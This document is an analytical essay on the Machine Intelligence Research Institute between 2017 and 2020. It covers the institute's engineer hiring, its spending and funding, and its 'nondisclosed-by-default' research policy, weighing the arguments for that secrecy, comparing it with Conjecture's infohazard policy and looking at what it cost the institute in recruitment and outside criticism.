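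Shlegeris replied publicly to this account. He called Arthur a good programmer who had done well on the task, but he had suspected before the workshop that Arthur did not know enough about AI safety to be a good fit straight away, and he thought the workshop confirmed this. Arthur had reasonably assumed that MIRI might mainly want developers and let them learn the rest on the job. His case suggests that a strong programmer with little background in AI safety could get an interview, but that MIRI wanted new staff to know more before they started. This would have made the pool of suitable engineers considerably smaller than the published bar implied.

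The workshop was an awkward place to assess candidates. Arthur found it hard to speak candidly about his feelings in group exercises while people in the room were deciding whether to hire him. Before the workshop, he also had no idea what he would do at MIRI, and secrecy about the research can only have made that harder to find out. Shlegeris agreed that combining a workshop with a job interview was awkward and said he did not know how to improve it.

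The second applicant, Viktoriya, wrote in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* that she applied to be a software engineer in February 2020, while living in Russia. Shlegeris turned her down after the quiz but offered a list of tasks, each about a week's work, that could get her back into the process. She completed one. Two months later, he told her that the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he would put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. She did not hear from MIRI again about the job, although she posted publicly about it in 2021.

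Viktoriya suspected that the pandemic was mostly an excuse. She pointed out that MIRI hired at least three other people during it, and guessed that by the end of February 2020 it no longer needed programmers and wanted people with new research ideas instead. Her guess fits what happened to her, but MIRI had announced plans for ten more hires and ten more workshops less than three months before she applied. More likely, the pandemic interrupted hiring and MIRI then lost confidence in the research it had wanted engineers for, so it had little reason to resume. Poor administration probably contributed too. A former staff member who had handled applications replied that MIRI recorded them in a task-tracking system but never checked how many people were still waiting for an answer. Some waited a long time, and others never got a reply.

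### What the expansion cost

MIRI's spending grew much faster than its research team. MIRI published the projections below before each year began, except for the 2017 figure, which is a revision made during that year. The spending figures for 2019 and 2020 are estimates MIRI made in December of each year, before the accounts had closed. The staff numbers for 2017 and 2018 are calculated backwards from the later total.

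| Year | Projected spending | Actual spending | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.25 million | just under $2.1 million | about 11 at year's end |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million | about 14 at year's end |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | about $6 million | 19 at year's end |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | slightly above $7.4 million | 20 in February |

Between 2017 and 2019, MIRI's spending nearly tripled while its research team grew by about 70 per cent. Annual spending per research staff member rose from roughly $190,000 to $315,000. These figures include all of MIRI's spending, including operations staff, interns and rent, so they are not estimates of salaries.

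MIRI's original plan is a better comparison because it already allowed for growth. In December 2017, MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019 if it added about ten people. It actually spent about $6 million and added eight. Under the plan, the annual budget would have risen from an estimated $1.9 million in 2017 by around $160,000 for each new person. The actual increase was nearly $490,000 per person.

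Much of the difference arose because MIRI chose to spend more on things other than new researchers. MIRI said it had received more money than expected and found more ways to use it. In 2018 it spent about $300,000 more than planned on its new office. The space became available in November, two months before MIRI could move in, and its open layout needed renovation. MIRI could have saved money by taking a worse office, but it wanted one where researchers could concentrate. It also raised the pay of some existing staff who had been earning well below market rates, hired more operations staff and paid unexpectedly high legal fees for visas. Most of the remaining unplanned spending on programmes went to the workshops.

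Some of these costs would not recur, but spending rose by more than $2 million again in 2019. MIRI's projection of $4.8 million for that year had left out the cost of moving offices, and MIRI had warned that most of the uncertainty came from how many people it would hire. By early 2019 its internal estimates were higher. MIRI gave no breakdown of the overrun when it announced the total that December, so the published figures do not show how much of the overrun paid for new staff.

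In March 2020, MIRI responded to the pandemic by moving most of its operations to more rural areas. MIRI (2020) attributed most of its spending above the $6.8 million estimate for that year to relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus. Even at the estimated amount, its spending would have risen by about $800,000 over 2019.

Part of the money improved conditions for MIRI's existing staff, and part helped train people who went to other organisations, so it would be misleading to treat nearly half a million dollars as the cost of adding one researcher. But building and running a larger team was much more expensive than MIRI had expected when it decided to grow.

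### Where the money came from

MIRI could afford this because 2017 was by far its best fundraising year up to then. It raised about $5.85 million, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and spent just under $2.1 million. According to MIRI, about 42 per cent of the donations came in cryptocurrency, which had risen sharply in price. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in the cryptocurrency ether, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave about $765,000. Three professional poker players gave almost $300,000 in bitcoin as part of a matching campaign. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million, the first instalment of its three-year grant.

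Lack of money had constrained MIRI in 2015 and 2016, but during the two-year expansion the harder problem was finding suitable people who were willing to come. MIRI set three fundraising targets when it announced the expansion. The second, $850,000, would pay for the full two-year plan, and the third, $1.25 million, would let it add people about twice as quickly if hiring went better than expected. MIRI raised about $2.5 million, twice its highest target, and still added slightly fewer people than it had originally planned.

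Donations stayed high in 2018, at just over $5.1 million. The share in cryptocurrency fell to 23 per cent. Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million, including the money for retraining grants, and one person in Canada gave $1.02 million, the largest donation MIRI had received from an individual. Another $529,000 came through the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement. MIRI again raised more than it spent, which left it with reserves for further hiring.

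Support from individuals then weakened. In December 2019, MIRI tried to raise $1 million and received $601,120, compared with about $950,000 in the previous year's fundraiser. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* listed several possible reasons, though MIRI didn't know how much each mattered. Some donors were waiting for the price of ether to recover, while others objected to the private research or felt unable to judge it. Changes to American tax law may have affected when people gave. MIRI also depended on a few large gifts in each fundraiser, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000, so some of the decline could have been chance. MIRI still had enough reserves to cover more than a year of spending.

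As a result, Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's income rose from about a fifth in 2017 to more than two thirds by December 2020. By then, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grant-maker), and about $1.1 million from everyone else.

The total of about $6.4 million was roughly $1 million less than MIRI expected to spend in 2020. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to settle its plans before asking donors for more. It budgeted between $6 million and $7.5 million for 2021, about the same as it had just spent, and no longer mentioned the ten additional hires.

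## Why did MIRI stop publishing by default?

In April 2017, MIRI began keeping one part of its research secret as a temporary measure. By November 2018, it had adopted a general rule of keeping most results inside the organisation. Nate Soares explained MIRI's reasons when he announced the rule. Some of them support secrecy, while others only support spending less time on papers.

### From a temporary measure to a general rule

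MIRI's staff were already cautious before 2017. In his announcement, Nate Soares quoted Anna Salamon, who recalled that they had "paranoidly" tried to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. They had done something similar before publishing timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of rational choice.

In April 2017, MIRI gave two reasons for keeping its exploratory research private for the time being. It wanted to avoid hastening AGI even slightly, because that could leave less time for alignment research. It also wanted to spare its researchers from weighing the safety of each new result. In a footnote, MIRI added that any research group unsure whether a result could hasten AGI should generally keep it private unless the group has strong reasons to share it. MIRI planned to review its exploratory research that autumn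 and consider making some projects public.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a trustworthy AGI project would need much stricter secrecy. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published in 2022, he listed "research closure" as one of six requirements, meaning that the project must be able to keep its code and ideas within a trustworthy group, so that they would not get out simply because publishing was normal. He expected that if the main ideas leaked from a project on course to build a safe AGI, someone else could build an unsafe one with a tenth of the labour.

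MIRI used the same phrase a month later in describing the kind of project it hoped would build AGI first. MIRI was not building AGI, so the requirement did not apply to it directly. It also said in the same post that it aimed to share new insights and techniques with leading developers. But its leaders evidently saw secrecy as a normal part of responsible AI research.

The private share of MIRI's work then grew. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant's forecast of the coming year's progress left out research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon. Soares announced the nondisclosed-by-default policy on 22 November 2018. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers in a free online repository before peer review. The news site Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called MIRI's policy the most extreme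 reaction it had seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work. MIRI had been "increasingly" adopting the policy since early 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018), published six days after the announcement.

Soares wrote that MIRI would have adopted the policy years earlier if its drawbacks had not been so large. By the time it did, MIRI no longer thought that outreach was what it did best, since many other people now worked on drawing attention to AI safety. It also had more money, so it could more easily risk deterring donors who wanted to see results.

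### What the rule said

Under the new policy, most of MIRI's results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, usually based on "a specific anticipated safety upside". A lack of foreseeable harm was not normally enough to justify publication.

Suppose a MIRI researcher proved a theorem about how an agent can trust its successor, and colleagues could think of no danger in it and no particular use for it. The researcher could have published it under the principle in the 2017 footnote, because nobody had reason to think it would hasten AGI, but under the 2018 rule it would normally have stayed private.

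Soares did not say who would make the decisions, how soon MIRI would reconsider a private result, or which subjects were most dangerous. MIRI could release a result without publishing it, by sharing it with other closed safety groups or with organisations it considered careful about security and committed to the common good.

The rule applied to MIRI's research overall, including Agent Foundations, although much of that work remained public. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that public progress fell short of Garrabrant's forecast in three of five areas and matched it in the other two. More of the year's research had stayed private than he had anticipated, so MIRI warned readers not to treat these results as a measure of its overall progress.

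Researchers could also negotiate exceptions. Evan Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he had discussed the policy with MIRI before joining in 2019, and they had agreed that his research agenda was a reasonable exception. A commenter on his post wrote that a research programme should be public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be. The commenter thought the policy was mainly meant to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, not to "make them jump through hoops".

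### Could alignment research speed up AI?

MIRI's main argument for secrecy was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more capable systems. Soares used two existing pieces of mathematics to show how much this effect could vary.

One was interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of errors in calculations. Suppose a surveyor measures a square plot at 4 square metres, but the true area could be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.1. An ordinary program takes the square root of 4 and returns a side of 2 metres, with no indication of how far off that might be. A program that uses interval arithmetic works with both ends of the range:

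√[3.9, 4.1] = [√3.9, √4.1] ≈ [1.975, 2.025]

The side is therefore between about 1.975 and 2.025 metres. A larger area always has a longer side, so the smallest area gives the shortest side and the largest area the longest. The programmer also has to round the lower bound down to 1.974 and the upper bound up to 2.025. The square root of 3.9 is 1.9748…, so a lower bound of exactly 1.975 would wrongly exclude a few possible answers.

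Interval arithmetic makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. In this example, the computer has to find two square roots instead of one. Discovering it would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, Soares wanted to distribute them as widely as possible once they were reasonably easy to explain, so that the people building AI would adopt them.

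His other example was probability theory. It is not enough on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But researchers relied on probability and statistics to develop machine learning, and still use them to understand their algorithms. A typical classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them could help people build powerful systems before anyone knew how to align them.

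MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, because that depends on what other people later build with it. An early probability theorist, for example, could not have foreseen image classifiers. Soares thought it was very hard to know which ideas might follow an insight five or ten years later, so he concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releasing its results and might have to delay them for a very long time.

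This argument is reasonable, and it applies better to the new research directions than to MIRI's earlier work. MIRI wanted foundations for optimization that would apply as broadly as gradient descent. Even if the first version was slow, a new general method for producing capable systems would interest people who cared only about capability. Logical induction had been public for two years, and Soares observed that machine learning researchers were not using it. That is mildly reassuring about MIRI's theoretical work, but the consequences might take ten years to appear, so two years is too short to rule them out.

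However, the argument applies unevenly to alignment research. In the LessWrong discussion of Bensinger's post, a reader called rk asked whether one could consistently be cautious about fundamental insights into intelligence while openly sharing work on aligning systems that don't need such insights. The two seem consistent. A policy based only on the capabilities risk could have restricted publication by subject instead of keeping most research private by default.

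The risk of publishing also depended on how good MIRI's research was. Soares wrote that most of MIRI's expected impact came from scenarios where its deconfusion work eventually succeeded, and those are also the scenarios where its ideas could be dangerous. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by most of MIRI's earlier results. If the private work was similar, publishing it would have carried little risk. Secrecy made this harder to check, because it kept the work from people who might have shown that it was unimportant or wrong.

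Another common objection is that someone else will soon publish the same idea anyway. Yudkowsky expected people to say this even in organisations that nominally accepted secrecy, and to suspect anyone who disagreed of arrogance. He thought a responsible AGI project needed a lead of a year or two over its rivals, so in his view even a few months' delay could matter. The longer others would take to find an idea, the more harm MIRI could prevent by keeping it secret, but the longer safety researchers would have to do without it.

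Soares conceded that the capabilities risk matters less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because nobody would have much time to turn MIRI's concepts into more capable systems first. This concession is awkward for MIRI, which had begun keeping its exploratory work private just as its staff moved towards shorter timelines. Soares answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he would not be comfortable with a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. That is sensible, since the danger would be hard to reverse. But secrecy also does more harm if AGI is near, because other safety researchers need useful ideas quickly, and a result that MIRI holds back for years may come too late to help them.

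### Thinking more freely

MIRI also argued that secrecy would help its researchers have ideas. The researchers knew that an alignment insight might help capabilities researchers, and that they would need to think about this before sharing it. According to Soares, many of them had started to flinch away from new ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. He thought they were avoiding a wide area that might contain most of the deep insights they were looking for. If a conversation was certain to stay private, they could develop an idea together before judging its safety. Soares thought this helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

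Soares's evidence came from closed research retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nobody would share what they discussed. He and other researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. He did not say how many sessions or participants there were, or compare the ideas from closed sessions with those from open ones. A retreat also removes interruptions and gives colleagues a long time together, which could produce the same feeling. And researchers may feel freer without having better ideas. The reports are a good reason to think that the inhibition was real for some staff, but weak evidence that secrecy produced more or better research.

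David Manheim gave some outside support in the LessWrong discussion. He recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats in case they give someone ideas. Manheim said that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost". His point also counts partly against MIRI's policy, which let staff speak openly with each other but made them more guarded with everyone else, including researchers who might have helped them.

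Soares wrote that MIRI encouraged a conservative attitude to security, under which many insights near alignment counted as potentially relevant to capabilities until proven harmless. That attitude probably made MIRI's researchers more hesitant to share new ideas. Researchers elsewhere who worried less about the risk would have had less to gain from the same policy.

MIRI could also have obtained much of this benefit with a milder rule, under which researchers hold private discussions and decide afterwards what to publish, as many academics do with early drafts. Soares replied that people underestimate how much they think about an audience until they spend a long time in a closed room, knowing that nothing will get out any time soon. If he was right, a firm expectation of secrecy helps in a way that ordinary private conversation doesn't, though only the researchers could judge how much.

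### Writing papers and sharing half-formed ideas

Soares expected MIRI to reach important insights faster if its researchers did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience. He pointed out that early scientific work often came from people working alone or far from others, perhaps because they did not have to keep translating new ideas into familiar terms. Some startup founders also reported that they concentrated better when working in secret. Soares didn't consider the gain in focus a major reason by itself.

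Ben Pace found this argument persuasive. In the LessWrong discussion, he quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of isolated work in the 1940s with giving him confidence in his own judgement. Grothendieck thought that many contemporaries more brilliant than he was had achieved less because they stayed within limits set by others. But people remember Grothendieck because he succeeded, and his story doesn't show how many isolated researchers spent years on a mistake that a colleague could have pointed out.

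MIRI had viewed papers quite differently a year and a half earlier, when it explained its 2017 decision. It acknowledged that writing takes researchers' time but said that the benefits of the writing process and the papers would often be greater. Soares wrote that working on "Logical Induction" had left the researchers writing it less confused. If the purpose of research is to make ideas clear, explaining them is part of the work, and a team that writes less may be slower to notice what it does not understand. MIRI could still have asked its staff to write for each other.

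Researchers can spend less time writing papers without keeping their ideas secret. Donald Hobson, another reader, suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident that a subject was safe. He expected dedicated readers to work through them even if they were badly written.

Soares doubted that such notes would help many people. He compared MIRI's research with that of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena. Faraday was guided by intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same intuitions in a few lines of mathematics that most scientists could simply learn. Soares thought MIRI's work at the time was at best like Faraday's journal. People who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it was doing the research, so he preferred to wait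 until it had something closer to Maxwell's equations.

The comparison explains well why a large audience might gain little from early notes, but it does not show that nobody would. Soares wrote that Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, so Faraday's long and difficult account had at least one extremely valuable reader. MIRI invited outside researchers with similar interests to get in touch or apply for a job. But someone who can complete another person's theory may be a stranger, who could not have known that MIRI had a problem they could solve.

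A commenter called TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI systems do, including systems that optimise only mildly. He understood why MIRI had adopted the policy and thought it might be beneficial. But he said it would be frustrating to spend his time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Hobson was concerned about students, because many learned about the field from MIRI's public research years before they were ready to work in it. He thought AGI was probably far enough away that some future breakthroughs would come from people who were not yet researchers.

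### Postponing the decision to publish

MIRI could not withdraw a result after publishing it, so Soares wanted to delay deciding whether to publish until MIRI knew more about where an idea led. Its staff could then decide which findings to develop further and who should see them. They could also consider differential technological development, the strategy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

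This argument favours delay whenever MIRI can expect to learn something useful by waiting. Soares recognised that waiting also has drawbacks. The later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely someone has already duplicated the work. Those losses are also irreversible, since a doctoral student who spends two years rediscovering a private result cannot recover that time when MIRI publishes it.

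The argument also depends on someone going back to old results and deciding whether to release them. The default made it easy to leave a result private, because researchers needed a reason only to release it. A team in a hurry to make new discoveries will rarely stop to review old ones.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five costs of the policy:

- MIRI would have more difficulty attracting and assessing new researchers, because it would have fewer opportunities to try out collaborations.
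- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress because MIRI would not share useful insights with them as it found them.
- Visitors, remote scholars and other outsiders would give MIRI less scientific feedback.
- Donors would have less evidence that the work was worth supporting, which would make it harder to raise money.
- MIRI would have to deal with the social costs and practical burden of keeping research private.

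He expected these costs to be substantial. MIRI would try hard to offset the damage to recruitment, mainly through its workshops and other programmes. He was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, because he thought they had gained little from MIRI's early ideas. The remaining three costs would "probably be paid in full". He still predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research overall.

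The recruitment problem came just as MIRI was trying to expand. In its fundraising post that month, MIRI (2018) advised people who wanted Agent Foundations jobs to discuss alignment problems on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where it could watch them work on the real problems before offering them a job. Engineers for the private research could not demonstrate their abilities this way.

Losing feedback was probably just as serious, because MIRI's staff had few concrete tests of their progress and all worked within the same research tradition. John Maxwell wrote in the LessWrong discussion that NASA has asked three independent teams to design the same software because they are unlikely to make an error in the same place. He thought the same reasoning supported having several independent AI safety teams, since one could overlook a fatal flaw that others would notice. Secrecy might help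 such teams stay independent, but they can only catch each other's mistakes if they eventually compare their work.

Pace accepted the policy on the assumption that MIRI would focus entirely on research for the next few years, but considered it a very bad strategy for building a field. Soares more or less agreed that MIRI was giving up field-building. He believed that small communities often produce deconfusion and that the results spread quickly once they are clear. The policy therefore depended on MIRI's own small community succeeding. If it failed, outsiders would have gained little from its attempts and might repeat them.

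### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, an AI safety company, also kept research private, and its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more detailed than MIRI's written policy. It defines an infohazard as information that could bring AGI closer by making AI systems more capable. Its examples include code or techniques for training neural networks faster, and even the fact that Conjecture is interested in using a particular technique to do so.

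Conjecture's policy classed projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know the contents of a secret project. Private projects were open to certain groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation, and public projects were open to everyone. One coordinator, Connor Leahy, had access to all secret and private projects. Staff who deliberately leaked secrets would lose their jobs.

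Conjecture restricted secrets even among its own staff because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each person has an independent probability p of keeping it, the probability that all n people do so is pⁿ. Conjecture calculated that 30 people have a 74 per cent chance of keeping a secret if each is 99 per cent reliable, 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable. For a team of 20, the size of MIRI's research staff in early 2020, the same formula gives about 82, 36 and 12 per cent. Real people are not independent, since they share habits and security measures, but the calculation shows why an "internal-only" rule offers less protection as an organisation grows.

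Conjecture saw more value in sharing than MIRI did. It wrote that people need information to choose research priorities, check that colleagues are doing useful work, avoid duplicating projects and prevent destructive competition. It also thought that asking many people about a project "helps a lot". It estimated that 99 per cent of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their entire value comes from sharing them. Soares, by contrast, had expected most outsiders to find little use for early ideas.

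The two organisations also had different defaults. Conjecture made a new project secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", whereas MIRI kept most results private unless it saw a specific benefit in releasing them. A harmless theorem with no obvious use could therefore be public at Conjecture but would normally stay private at MIRI. In practice, Conjecture did not apply "conceivably" very strictly, since its guidance allowed staff to discuss an idea openly if it was useful for alignment and had only a small chance of improving capabilities.

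Conjecture's task was easier in one respect. A faster way to train a network is recognisably dangerous on this view, while MIRI was worried about concepts whose uses might emerge only years later, which no list of examples could have identified in advance. But Conjecture also planned a safeguard that does not depend on recognising danger immediately. It would make a private project public only if all the project's members agreed and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company approved. MIRI could have got some outside criticism without publishing anything by having a similar group examine its private research.

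## How did the secrecy work in practice?

In 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be nondisclosed by default, but it said little about how this would work day to day. Staff later explained some of it in public discussions, and Jessica Taylor, who had left in 2017, described how the secrecy looked to a researcher outside the secret projects. Their accounts differ most on how freely colleagues could talk to each other.

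### Closed rooms and retreats

Soares valued the freedom from an audience in closed rooms and retreats, and that freedom also influenced research that MIRI intended to publish. In a passage that a reader copied into the discussion of Bensinger's post, Soares wrote that MIRI had been encouraging researchers to follow the directions they found most compelling, to treat explanation as a secondary priority, and not to worry about making their ideas persuasive or easy to defend. Outsiders therefore got less help understanding even the public work.

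From March 2020, during the pandemic, many of MIRI's research staff lived and worked together in quarantine groups in fairly rural areas. MIRI reported that many of them found surprisingly large benefits. Coordination felt faster, feedback came sooner, and the researchers put more effort into experiments that could change their plans. MIRI compared this with shorter, small research retreats, where its staff had long noticed an unusual number of productive conversations. It credited the quiet and the company of other researchers, but acknowledged that much of the energy at retreats probably comes from their being new and short.

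MIRI did not mention confidentiality as a reason for the improvement. Most of the research had already been private in Berkeley, so secrecy cannot explain why the work went better in the countryside. These are again the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that some of what Soares had valued in closed retreats came from seclusion, which MIRI could have had while still publishing its results.

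### How much researchers could decide

In his public question-and-answer session in November 2019, Shlegeris said that MIRI had a fairly flat management structure, in which engineers on the private research made many of their own decisions about what to work on and how. They therefore needed a good understanding of everything the team was doing and of how their own work fitted in, so the team must have shared a good deal internally.

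MIRI repeated this description in its fundraising post a month later. It said it respected its researchers' ability to form their own view of the alignment problem and of what the field needed next, and added that Soares had recently expressed similar thoughts about how MIRI applied nondisclosure.

Researchers had more freedom to withhold results than to publish them. The commenter on Hubinger's post who wanted little bureaucracy also warned that machine learning researchers have strong incentives to publish, and that many would call their work obviously safe when the evidence did not justify it. The commenter wanted a workplace where people could feel good about deciding not to publish. A MIRI researcher who thought a result was harmless therefore had some right to say so, but also had reason to doubt that judgment.

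A member of a small team that later worked with Soares on a private project described this kind of decision in an online discussion. The team worried that it had little chance of a big success, partly because it was inexperienced. Sharing its ideas, meanwhile, might carry a 15 per cent chance of substantially advancing capabilities whether or not the project succeeded. If p is the chance of success, B the benefit of success and H the harm from advancing capabilities, the expected value of working openly is

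pB − 0.15H.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit would be five times the harm. Working openly is then worthwhile if p is above 3 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of success gives an expected gain of 0.35H, while a 1 per cent chance gives an expected loss of 0.10H. But the team member wrote that people can hardly tell these two chances apart in such cases, and called all the numbers very rough.

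A calculation like this cannot settle a disagreement, so the decision depends on whose judgement the team trusts. By this account, Soares trusted his own intuition more than any argument the two of them could put into words. The team member thought this had distorted their discussions, and wanted the project to become less private once it had specific research directions that outsiders could comment on.

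Reviewing results one at a time was also slow. One reader of MIRI's posts noted that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. A small organisation could not have done that for every theorem. The nondisclosed-by-default policy avoided most of this work because a result needed careful review only if somebody wanted to release it.

### Taylor's account of 2017

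Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so she saw only the beginning of the secrecy, well before MIRI announced a general rule. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders began to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and other researchers not to ask each other about their work. They were supposed to discuss it with an executive, who could put them in touch with anyone doing similar work.

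Taylor explained that asking colleagues about their projects could expose the existence of a secret one. If people with ordinary projects answer freely, anyone who declines reveals that they have a secret project. A ban on asking prevents this. Conjecture later gave one coordinator a similar overview of all its projects, although its staff could at least read the policy.

A rule like the one Taylor described makes it harder for researchers to discover that they are working on related problems. MIRI had seven research fellows and assistants in March 2017, or 21 possible pairs. Without the rule, any pair might find a connection by talking. Under it, the executive had to know all the projects well enough to notice the connection for them. That is manageable when two people are writing similar software, but much harder in conceptual research, where finding the connection is often the discovery,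 as in Soares's example of order theory.

The rule also fits poorly with Soares's argument that secrecy let his researchers think without inhibition. Secrecy could have helped the people within a particular closed group in this way, but it left researchers outside that group with fewer people to talk to than before.

The restrictions Taylor described went beyond technical results. She disagreed with MIRI's leaders about security and about how soon AGI would arrive, and wrote that people tried hard to change her mind. They told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract and without discussing any new algorithm. MIRI also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about the subject in the community around LessWrong would make AGI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work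 and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

One more forecast seems unlikely to have done much harm, since MIRI had itself announced that its senior staff expected AGI sooner. But the announcement gave no numbers, and the staff may have thought a convincing case for a particular date would attract more people to the race to build AGI.

MIRI was similarly cautious about discussing its own strategy. In December 2017, it promised to explain soon what it thought a responsible AGI project would need. When someone asked about this two years later during Shlegeris's question-and-answer session, a colleague replied for MIRI that some of the topics were reasonably sensitive, that its staff had repeatedly failed to find wording they were comfortable publishing, and that he did not expect any big posts on the subject within six months. This supports Taylor's point that MIRI was guarded about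 more than algorithms, though it does not confirm any particular conversation she reported.

### Soares's reply

When Taylor published a second, longer post later in 2021, Soares replied in the comments that many of her claims in both posts seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He said he had felt a barrier to communication between them since the end of her time at MIRI. He gave his own recollections only where she had cited him personally, and was not entirely sure he had identified the right conversations. He also said he still appreciated her research.

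Taylor thanked him for trying to correct the record, but said that these events were years old and nobody's memory was perfect. She said she could report what people had said and the most reasonable interpretation of it, but not what they had meant. She acknowledged that she could have asked more questions at the time, but said she had been under stress and worried about the consequences of asking. Another participant in the discussion quoted her as saying that she remembered hearing about one policy at a meeting, as an instruction from above, though not everyone else remembered it.

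Other readers were harsher. One thought that any given paraphrase by Taylor was more likely than not to misrepresent the speaker, partly because she had picked out remarks she found surprising or objectionable. Taylor wrote that she had been a "dissident" in 2017 and had tried to gather people into a splinter group, so she was recalling a conflict in which she, like Soares, had taken a side. But she also counted her work at MIRI among her best research and did not regret choosing it over a job at Google.

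Taylor's description of the ban on asking is more credible than her reports of what individuals meant, because a rule is easier to remember accurately than the tone of a conversation. The rule also had a clear purpose, and it suits an organisation that had just begun to keep projects secret. But the account depends on her memory alone, and she did not say who introduced the rule or how long it lasted.

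Shlegeris's description of well-informed engineers and Taylor's account could both be accurate. He was describing a team in 2019 that MIRI had hired mostly to work on the private research. She was describing an organisation in 2017 where only some people were part of the secret projects. MIRI may have relaxed the rule as it grew, or people may have talked freely within a project but stayed guarded with everyone else. Years later, a participant in another LessWrong discussion wrote that MIRI's confidentiality norms had reportedly been "fairly paralyzing for some people in important ways". That is second-hand, but it suggests that others besides Taylor found the norms difficult.

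### Losing outside criticism

Soares had expected the policy to reduce scientific feedback from outsiders, and Shlegeris confirmed that it did. Shlegeris worried very little about losing criticism from people who would not have studied the work closely anyway. He was more concerned about losing feedback from the few outsiders who knew it well enough to help, such as Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who had made significant contributions to MIRI's research. Under the policy, MIRI had less access to Christiano's ideas about its problems.

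When MIRI's research was open, most academics and companies took no interest in it, according to one participant in an online discussion. A handful of LessWrong regulars engaged with it, and two of them, Christiano and Wei Dai, said they did not see why the approach would work. The policy therefore shut out only a few critics, but they were among the best MIRI had.

Shlegeris thought the loss was tolerable for two reasons. First, the field was young, and he did not think alignment researchers had a tradition comparable to that of physicists, who have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument tend to be wrong. He found it plausible that people with different intuitions should work separately for a while and hope that some of them eventually produce something that persuades the others. Second, he observed that talking to well-informed people who disagreed had rarely changed MIRI's strategy,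 although it often changed the minds of individual researchers, including his own. Another participant in the session estimated that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, and perhaps more than 100, arguing about the merits of their approaches.

If dozens of hours with an expert critic made little difference to MIRI's strategy, the critic may have had nothing useful to add, or MIRI's leaders may have been unusually hard to persuade. In the second case, MIRI needed more outside pressure. Shlegeris acknowledged that by engaging less with critics, MIRI was probably making it more likely that it was "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he considered the risk worth taking.

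Secrecy also made ordinary conversations between safety researchers less useful. Shlegeris described talking to someone at another organisation who could not tell him certain things, while he could not tell them about his own work. One of them compared the pair to people sliding on ice who have pushed away from each other and can no longer change course. MIRI was only one cause, since several safety groups had beliefs based on arguments they were reluctant to share.

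Soares had also predicted that outsiders would make slower progress without MIRI's insights. There is no good evidence on how much the secrecy slowed them. Outside researchers can't tell whether they have rediscovered MIRI's private results, because MIRI has not published them. If the private work contained little that others could have used, the slowdown was small.

### Joining on trust

Secrecy meant that engineers had to accept a job without knowing much about the research. Shlegeris had done this himself. He read a lot of MIRI's public writing to assess its approach, but later thought he had done this badly, and he joined without a strong understanding of why the work made sense. He joined partly because Soares's thoughts on computer science and physics had deeply impressed him, and Yudkowsky's writing suggested an exceptionally clever person. Shlegeris also knew functional programming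 and could help with recruitment, so he expected to be more useful at MIRI than elsewhere.

He still had doubts after seeing the private research. In 2019, he sometimes thought that he was well suited to helping MIRI and should stop worrying about whether its directions were right. At other times, he was unsure they were good and thought he should perhaps spend more time evaluating them.

It is harder to tell whether secrecy reduced the number of recruits. In November 2018, Shlegeris had predicted that MIRI would hire about ten engineers over the following year, and it hired around five. He gave several reasons for the shortfall:

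- MIRI had become more selective, because it found that small differences in an engineer's ability made relatively large differences to their output.
- Its code used advanced Haskell techniques that helped programmers who understood them and hindered those who did not.
- It had too few managers to supervise people who could not direct their own work.
- It increasingly used internships and trials before making offers, so hiring lagged behind recruitment.

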